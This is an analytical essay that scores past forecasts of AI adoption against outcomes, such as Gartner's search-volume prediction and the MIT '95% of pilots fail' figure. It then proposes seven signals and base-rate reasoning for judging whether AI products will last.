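In February 2024 Gartner forecast that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. The forecast includes a quantity and a date, but it doesn't define "traditional" or specify a data source for checking the result. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* called it aggressive at the time, since Microsoft's Bing had added a chatbot in 2023 and gained hardly any share.

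The forecast was wrong about the number of searches. Google said in February 2026 that people had used its search engine more in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 American consumers and found that only about a third thought chatbots were as good as search engines for learning something new. It concluded that AI tools were far from replacing traditional channels.

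In its forecast, Gartner assumed that people would have to leave Google to get an AI answer. Google instead put AI answers at the top of its own results, much as search engines had begun answering short factual questions themselves while Ask Jeeves was losing ground. Google said in July 2025 that these summaries reached two billion people a month. This hurt websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Google shows summaries mainly for questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Gartner also warned that search marketing would lose business to chatbots, and a website owner who expected fewer visitors because of that warning would have been better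 prepared than one who ignored it.

### Where the 95% came from

In August 2025 newspapers reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Investors sold technology shares, and academics, including Senator, still repeat the figure. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues for NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

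Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated a tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit.

The 95% therefore includes companies that never tried. Out of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, so on these figures 75% of the organisations that ran pilots had no success. That is a poor result, but much less surprising than a 95% failure rate. Five percent of 52 organisations is also fewer than three, and the researchers described their numbers as only directionally accurate.

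The same report gives much better figures for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 80% of organisations had explored or piloted and nearly 40% had deployed. Employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without their employer's knowledge. The report recommended agents that remember and learn from their users, which is close to what NANDA works on.

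The 5% is similar to a figure from a McKinsey survey, in which about 6% of respondents attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant. Large gains were rare in both surveys, but saying that "95% fail" treats having no large gain yet as failure.

### Forecasts that have come due

The sample of forecasts with a date in 2024, 2025 or 2026 is small, and famous forecasts are again overrepresented. The table compares each forecast with the nearest available outcome.

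| Forecast | Predicted | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2023 | More than 80% of enterprises use generative AI | 2026 | 89% for any AI in McKinsey's survey; 40.7% of large US firms in the Census |
| Gartner, February 2024 | Search volume down 25% | 2026 | Google reported record use |
| Krithivasan, April 2024 | Minimal need for call centres | Perhaps 2025 | Employment fell by about 2% a year |
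| Gartner, July 2024 | At least 30% of generative AI projects abandoned after the trial stage | End of 2025 | Companies in one survey scrapped 46% of AI trials on average |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True of some teams at leading AI companies, far from true elsewhere |
| McKinsey's respondents, 2025 | 32% expect AI to cut their organisation's jobs | 2026 | About half that share reported cuts |
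| US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 20% to 23% expect to use AI | Within six months | 24.6% by early October |

Gartner's forecast that at least 30% of projects would be abandoned was right, or too low. The outcome in the table comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence's 2025 survey of about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe. But "at least 30%" is an easy threshold to meet, and companies run trials partly to find out which ideas to drop. Without knowing how many ordinary software trials companies abandon, nobody can say whether AI did badly.

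Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted how much code AI would write by a certain date but did not make clear whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but in McKinsey's survey, about two in ten organisations had moved coding agents beyond trials by mid-2026.

Forecasts of job losses have mostly been too high so far. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. A firm that stopped hiring junior workers could still report no change, and Punongbayan cites a Stanford study that found weaker hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In May 2025, Amodei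 said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Unemployment in the United States is far below that, but his forecast runs until 2030.

The most accurate forecast came from businesses' own plans. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share of businesses expecting to use AI within six months was close to, but slightly below, the share using it by October. Many of these businesses had already partly made the decision. Business respondents to McKinsey's survey were much less accurate about job cuts, a harder decision that was further off.

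### What the sceptics got wrong

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million two years later. Many commentators had concluded that the novelty had worn off when visits to its website fell by nearly 10% in June 2023, but the fall coincided with American schools' summer holidays.

In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of Census data in which AI use at the largest companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison redrew the chart a year later. Under the survey's new wording, use at those companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The change in wording means the two halves of the chart can't be joined, but the ten-point rise in eight months shows that large companies were not giving up AI.

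Forecasts that the models would stop improving did worst. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains from training larger models, and some readers took this to mean that rapid progress was over. Companies then trained models to reason at length before answering. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and progress has continued since.

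The psychologist Gary Marcus, the best-known sceptic, predicted better than his critics admit. He said that by the end of 2024 there would be seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, no massive advance, no reliable fix for false answers, and only modest corporate adoption and profits. He was right about companies and false answers. His prediction of no massive advance is harder to score, because the first reasoning models appeared that autumn. Sceptics, like the superforecasters of 2022, have been fairly good at predicting what companies would earn from the models but bad at predicting what the models could do.

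### Three possible endings

Senator's three endings for a boom, disillusionment, realism and explosion, each have some evidence behind them at the end of 2026.

He writes that the signs of disillusionment include companies shutting down pilots and grant applicants avoiding the term AI. Companies have shut down pilots, and the share reporting a gain in profit has stopped rising. But most of McKinsey's respondents plan to spend more on AI, and daily use is growing. Expert systems disappeared when the people who had them stopped using them, while the Census Bureau, Gallup and the tracker all show AI use growing.

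A financial crash could happen even if use of language models keeps rising. Senator puts corporate investment in AI above $252 billion in 2024, against about $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. That is more than 80 times as much after inflation, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Revenue has to be enormous to justify that much investment. If it isn't, share prices could collapse, as Ask Jeeves' did in 2000 while its use kept rising. The crash would probably not look like that of the Lisp machine makers, which were small companies selling mostly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world.

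Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely ending. The AI summary above Google's results fits this ending because it is one component of a larger product, as does the assistant that helps a support worker answer faster. The small share of employees who say AI has transformed their workplace also fits. By Senator's count, four of the nine papers on deployed systems at a 2025 conference on applied AI mentioned language models in their titles.

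The case for explosion rests on how quickly work is changing in a few places. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share that has moved AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to Tinkoff and colleagues, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Coding agents could also make it easier to connect a system to a company's data, which was slow and expensive in every earlier boom. People had to write XCON's rules, but a language model can write much of the code that connects it to an order database.

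The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives know their own firms, but most have seen little effect from AI so far, and they may be assuming that the next three years will resemble the last.

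## Which signals separated real capability from hype, and how can a forecaster use them?

Surveys can track the spread of language models because so many people already use them, but someone judging a new product has much less evidence. A hospital considering Watson for Oncology in 2017, or a manager offered an expert-system shell in 1985, had seen a demonstration, some test scores and a list of customers. Seven other facts would have been more useful, and a persistent buyer could have found out most of them at the time.

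### Seven facts a buyer could check

1. Results on the buyer's own cases. Take the last 100 orders, patients or emails in date order, run all of them through the system and count how many it gets right. Nobody then has a chance to pick the easy ones.
2. The cost of the next subject. Find out how many weeks of skilled work the vendor's latest customer or topic took, and compare that with its first. If the tenth took as long as the first, the vendor's costs will rise as fast as its sales.
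3. Yearly revision. Count the rules, templates or training cases that someone had to change in the past year, and divide by the total.
4. Repeated use by people who are free to stop. Of the people who first used the system six months ago, count those who used it last week. Leave out anyone whose employer requires it.
5. Hidden human work. Follow 100 cases from start to finish and add up the minutes people spend typing in data, checking answers and dealing with failures. Include the vendor's staff.
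6. The source of the vendor's income. Work out how much comes from consulting and custom work, and how much from selling the same product again. Listed companies often show this in their annual reports.
7. Independent evidence of outcomes. Look for a study by people the vendor doesn't pay that compares errors, costs or patients' health with and without the system.

Looking for hidden work would have caught Facebook's assistant M, whose users could not see how much its staff were doing.

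### Seven products, scored on what people knew at the time

The table scores each product using only what an outsider could have learned by the year in its column heading. Alexa's column therefore leaves out the losses in Amazon's devices business, which became public in 2024, and Watson's leaves out the IBM slides that leaked in 2018. "Unknown" means that outsiders had no good figure. MYCIN and XCON have no score for income because nobody sold them.

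| Signal | INTELLECT, 1985 | MYCIN, 1979 | XCON, 1987 | Ask Jeeves, 2001 | Alexa, 2019 | Watson for Oncology, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own cases | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cost of next subject | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Mixed | Bad | Good |
| Yearly revision | Unknown | Unknown | Bad | Unknown | Unknown | Bad | Mixed |
| Repeated free use | Unknown | None | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown | Good |
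| Hidden human work | Good | Bad | Mixed | Bad | Unknown | Bad | Mixed |
| Income from product | Unknown | – | – | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Independent outcomes | None | None | None | None | None | None | Mixed |
| What happened | Lasted in a small market | Never used on a ward | Still in use in 1989 | Gave up its editors' method | Many users, few uses | Faded; division sold in 2022 | 800 million weekly users by late 2025 |

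The scores are judgements, and several could have been different. XCON gets the only "good" for the buyer's own cases because Digital put nearly all its VAX-11 orders through it, whatever they contained. Its score for repeated use is mixed because staff had to use the program, but the company could have cancelled it and nearly did. Ask Jeeves is also mixed on repeated use because more than 90% of its corporate customers renewed, but visitors to its website asked fewer questions each.

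ChatGPT had been on sale for barely a year. It needed no new rules for each subject, and most of its 100 million weekly users could have stopped using it at any time. However, its free version was trained on text only up to September 2021, and users had to check its answers. The best independent evidence was an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in July 2023. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The experiment showed a real effect on work, but only for tasks the researchers had set.

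### Evidence that looked better than it was

Evidence helps a forecaster only if it is more common among products that last than among products that fade. A good demonstration was almost useless as evidence because nearly every product sold in the four booms had one.

Matching experts on a test was rarer, but it was still a poor guide to whether a system would be used. MYCIN matched experts and was never used on a ward. Even so, a buyer can reasonably require a good score, because a system that performs far worse than the people it is meant to help will probably not last.

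Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured the gap between capability and use in the current boom. They asked nearly 14,000 American workers, in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. Other researchers' earlier ratings of how far AI could help with each occupation's tasks explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the set of ratings. Clerical workers used AI less than the ratings implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker computer skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they worked used it more.

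AI use varied even among people doing the same task. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no single task had a usage rate above 70%. Since nearly everyone had access to the same tools, capability cannot explain much of that difference. Bick and colleagues found signs that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others, so use may grow with experience.

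The same study shows how vendors' usage logs can mislead. Logs leave out people who don't use the product, and software that sorts conversations by task usually has no data on the user's job. In the study, such software labelled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task officially listed for jobs held by only 2.4% of workers. Many of those users were probably lawyers or researchers editing as part of other work.

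Famous partners misled buyers too. IBM licensed INTELLECT, and two of the world's best-known cancer hospitals worked on Watson. But Memorial Sloan Kettering paid nothing, so its involvement was no evidence that the product was worth its price. A partner is better evidence if it pays what other customers pay and renews the contract.

A vendor's count of pilots or customers rises as long as it signs new ones faster than old ones give up, as happened with Watson for Oncology's hospital count. Sales figures can also mislead. According to Cutter Information Corp., VP-Expert, a $249 expert-system shell, had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, but a large portion went to schools, and many other buyers of small tools were only experimenting. A buyer would learn more by asking for the vendor's customer list from two years ago and calling the people on it.

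### Would the list have been right?

The list would have ranked the two clearest failures last, but it would have underrated XCON, perhaps the most successful expert system ever built. If "bad" and "none" both count as marks against a product, ChatGPT has zero, Alexa one, INTELLECT two, XCON and Ask Jeeves three each, and MYCIN and Watson for Oncology four each.

The yearly revision of half its rules, about 3,100 changes, counted most heavily against Digital's system. If each change took a developer half a day, the work would have needed about seven people, and at two days per change it would have needed 28. A second-hand estimate put Digital's savings at the equivalent of about 150 people a year. The cost of revision is therefore a bad sign only if it is large compared with what the system saves, and the same is true of the cost of adding the next subject. If a program saved a department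 only one salary, even seven developers would have cost more than it saved.

ChatGPT would have done badly in a test on a buyer's own cases. A bank that tried it in early 2023 on its last 100 customer emails would have found that it couldn't answer most of them, because it had no access to the customers' accounts. The bank would have been right not to let it answer customers, but its staff could still have benefited from it. Employees found their own uses for ChatGPT, such as rewording a difficult letter, that nobody would have thought to test. A forecaster who insisted on independent evidence of outcomes would have had to wait until the middle of 2023, when ChatGPT already had an enormous number of users.

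The list rated Alexa too favourably because the income test covers only whether a vendor sells a product or labour, not whether it makes money. Vendors' finances can also make a technology look worse than it is, as they did for expert systems in the late 1980s.

A larger objection is that the list was made in hindsight. Its author chose both the signals and the cases, already knowing how all seven products had turned out. With so few cases, it is easy to find a signal that seems to work. If 20 worthless signals each labeled every product a success or a failure by coin toss, any one of them would have a 6% chance of being right about at least six of the seven. The chance that at least one of the 20 would do so well is about 72%.

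Each of the seven signals has a plausible mechanism behind it, but people can usually think of a mechanism after the event. A fair test would be to take several dozen ordinary products from the 1980s, remove their names and later history from the documents, and ask strangers to score each product on the signals. The 1987 catalogue that Gill used would be a good place to start. Until someone does this, the signals are sensible questions for a buyer to ask, but we don't know how well they predict outcomes.

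### What research says about lasting use

Gill's study of expert systems comes closest to testing whether early signals predict which systems survive, and it gives little support to the usual signals. Most of the abandoned systems had worked, so a careful buyer would also ask who will maintain the system when its developer leaves and whether the staff who must use it want it.

Research on individual users suggests that first impressions are weak evidence of later use. In 1989 Fred Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw published a study of 107 business students who had a one-hour introduction to a word processor and could then choose whether to use it over the next 14 weeks. Their intentions after the first hour had a correlation of 0.35 with the use they reported at the end, and so accounted for only about 12% of the variation in reported use. Their intentions at the end had a correlation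 of 0.63 with reported use, but they gave both answers at the same time. Students also cared more about whether the program was useful than whether it was easy to use. The study supports waiting a few months before counting users, though one word processor at one business school is a narrow basis for doing so.

Companies can predict their own use of AI a few months ahead. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the AI use that American businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later, from 2023 to 2026. On average, the forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That error is small when a fifth of businesses use AI but large when a tenth or fewer do, as in the first years of the survey. At first, use grew more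 slowly than businesses expected. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Use then grew faster than expected, and lately forecasts and actual use have been close.

Businesses' reasons for adopting AI were a weaker guide. Highfill and Samuels also compared why businesses adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 with how their industries performed afterwards. Productivity grew somewhat faster in industries where many adopters wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where many wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly. The data cover whole industries, so they could easily obscure what happened at the companies that used AI.

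### From a signal to a probability

Gill's five-year survival rate of one-third is the best base rate from the earlier booms for a business system that is already working. If the same share of the remaining systems failed each year, about 80% would survive one year, 64% two years, 52% three years and 42% four years. A manager who needs a system for only two years can start from 64%. In practice, the losses were probably uneven.

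Suppose that a new system shows one of the signals, such as staff who still use it by choice after six months, and that 30 of 90 comparable systems will last five years. If 18 of those 30 show the signal, and 12 of the other 60 do, then 18 of the 30 systems with the signal last, so the new system's chance of lasting is 60%. Without the signal, its chance would be 20%, because 12 of those 60 systems last. A forecaster can get the same 60% from odds. The signal is three times as common among survivors (60% against 20%), so the starting odds of 1 to 2 become 3 to 2.

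The factor of three is invented. Nobody can measure the true factor because nobody recorded these signals for a large group of products before their outcomes were known. A factor of 1.5 would give 43%, and a factor of 10 would give 83%.

Multiplying by three again for each further signal would overstate the odds, because the signals often appear together. Ask Jeeves and Watson for Oncology, for example, did badly on both hidden work and the cost of the next subject because people prepared the answers by hand. If a second signal mostly repeats the first, a factor of 1.5 might be more appropriate. Two signals would then give a probability of 69%, rather than the 82% (odds of 9 to 2) from multiplying by three twice.

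The answer also depends on the comparison cases. The table applies the same invented factor of three to three base rates.

| Comparison cases | What counted as success | Base rate | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill's expert systems, 1987–1992 | Still in use after five years | 33% | 60% |
| Organisations that piloted an AI tool for a specific task, 2025 | Marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit | 25% | 50% |
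| AI trials in S&P Global's survey, 2025 | Company did not scrap the trial | 54% | 78% |

The 25% comes from the MIT project's very small sample. The 54% is high partly because a trial counts as a success until someone stops it. A forecaster who picked one of these sets after deciding what to believe could justify any estimate from even odds to nearly four in five.

A forecaster should write down the event first, then choose past cases that resemble the new one in the ways that mattered before: who pays, who enters the data, and whether users can stop using the system. A system that approves insurance claims inside one company has much in common with Gill's systems. ChatGPT in 2023 had little in common with them, because it cost nothing to try and its users did not have to build anything. Free websites would have been a better comparison, though nobody has a good count of the ones that failed.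 When two sets of cases seem equally suitable, the forecast should be a range.

### Panels and tournaments

Another approach is to ask many people for dated forecasts and score their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Every month, for at least three years, it asks computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Participants see in advance exactly how the organisers will settle each question, and accurate forecasts earn more money. Even so, the organisers had to drop a question about how much schools use AI in lessons because too many people misunderstood it.

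Around the start of 2025, a separate survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The table compares some of them with forecasts by LEAP's experts and by American businesses.

| Who forecast | What | Median or average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
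| AI Digest | Score on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| LEAP experts | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
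| LEAP experts | US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 | 6.3% in May 2026 |
| US businesses, late 2025 | Share using AI six months later | Over 20% | Just over 21% |

The revenue forecast is the most surprising. AI Digest's forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, even though half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. By contrast, market forecasts for AI in the 1980s were usually too high by a factor of two or more. Part of AI Digest's error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and it grew 4.8-fold over the next year. Even from that higher starting point, the two- to threefold growth that many forecasters assumed would have fallen far short.

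LEAP's forecast about software tasks measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. The panel made the forecast between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so most of a year's expected progress came in under three weeks.

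LEAP's forecast about work hours has done better so far, since 6.3% is about where a steady rise from 4% to 8% would be. The experts expect 18% by 2030 and the public expects 10%, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* on Manifold. LEAP's publications have given a starting point of 2% for September 2024 and about 4.1% for November 2024. The share of work hours cannot have doubled in two months, so the estimate must have changed. If it changes again, the experts could turn out right or wrong without any change in how people work.

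A general weakness of adoption forecasts is that the result depends on how adoption is measured. For the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve (2026) lists one survey that put AI use among American firms at 18% and another, weighted by number of employees, that put it at 78%. A forecast of "half of American businesses" would have been far from both figures.

Forecasters who do name their measure should also check that they can beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to come due from its 2022 tournament. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than these rules. The median of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member, but there was no sign that it beat the trend either. Many of the questions concerned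 slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules. The participants' forecasts were too low for AI test scores and far too high for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. As with robotaxis, that forecast depended on someone building and paying for the machines.

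A trend forecast for the use of language models is easy to make. The FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of employed American adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, about 1.6 points a quarter, the share would reach about 49% by the end of 2027. A forecaster who expects 60%, or 42%, should be able to explain why growth will speed up or slow down.

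*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends many more tournaments on questions that come due within six to 24 months, so that forecasters get practice and others can see who is accurate. In Jacob Steinhardt's series on test scores, machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. But skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on the early questions and their views on long-term catastrophic risks. Nobody has yet tested whether accuracy on short-range adoption questions carries over to long-range ones.

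Some of the most detailed adoption forecasts will take years to settle. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predicts that by 2035 American employment will fall by about 3% overall and by 17.2% in the occupations most exposed to AI. The government's projections show overall growth of about 3%. One of the hub's forecasters expects slower change, noting that jobs for photographic process workers took five years to halve even after digital cameras had made the work obsolete.

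Good forecasts have become much cheaper. In a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by a margin too small to rule out chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. A company that could never have paid a team of superforecasters can now get a comparable estimate on an ordinary question, such as next year's Census figure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it is still unclear how well the programs handle other kinds of question, including conditional ones, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. For example, a hospital might ask whether its doctors will still be using a system five years after it signs the contract.
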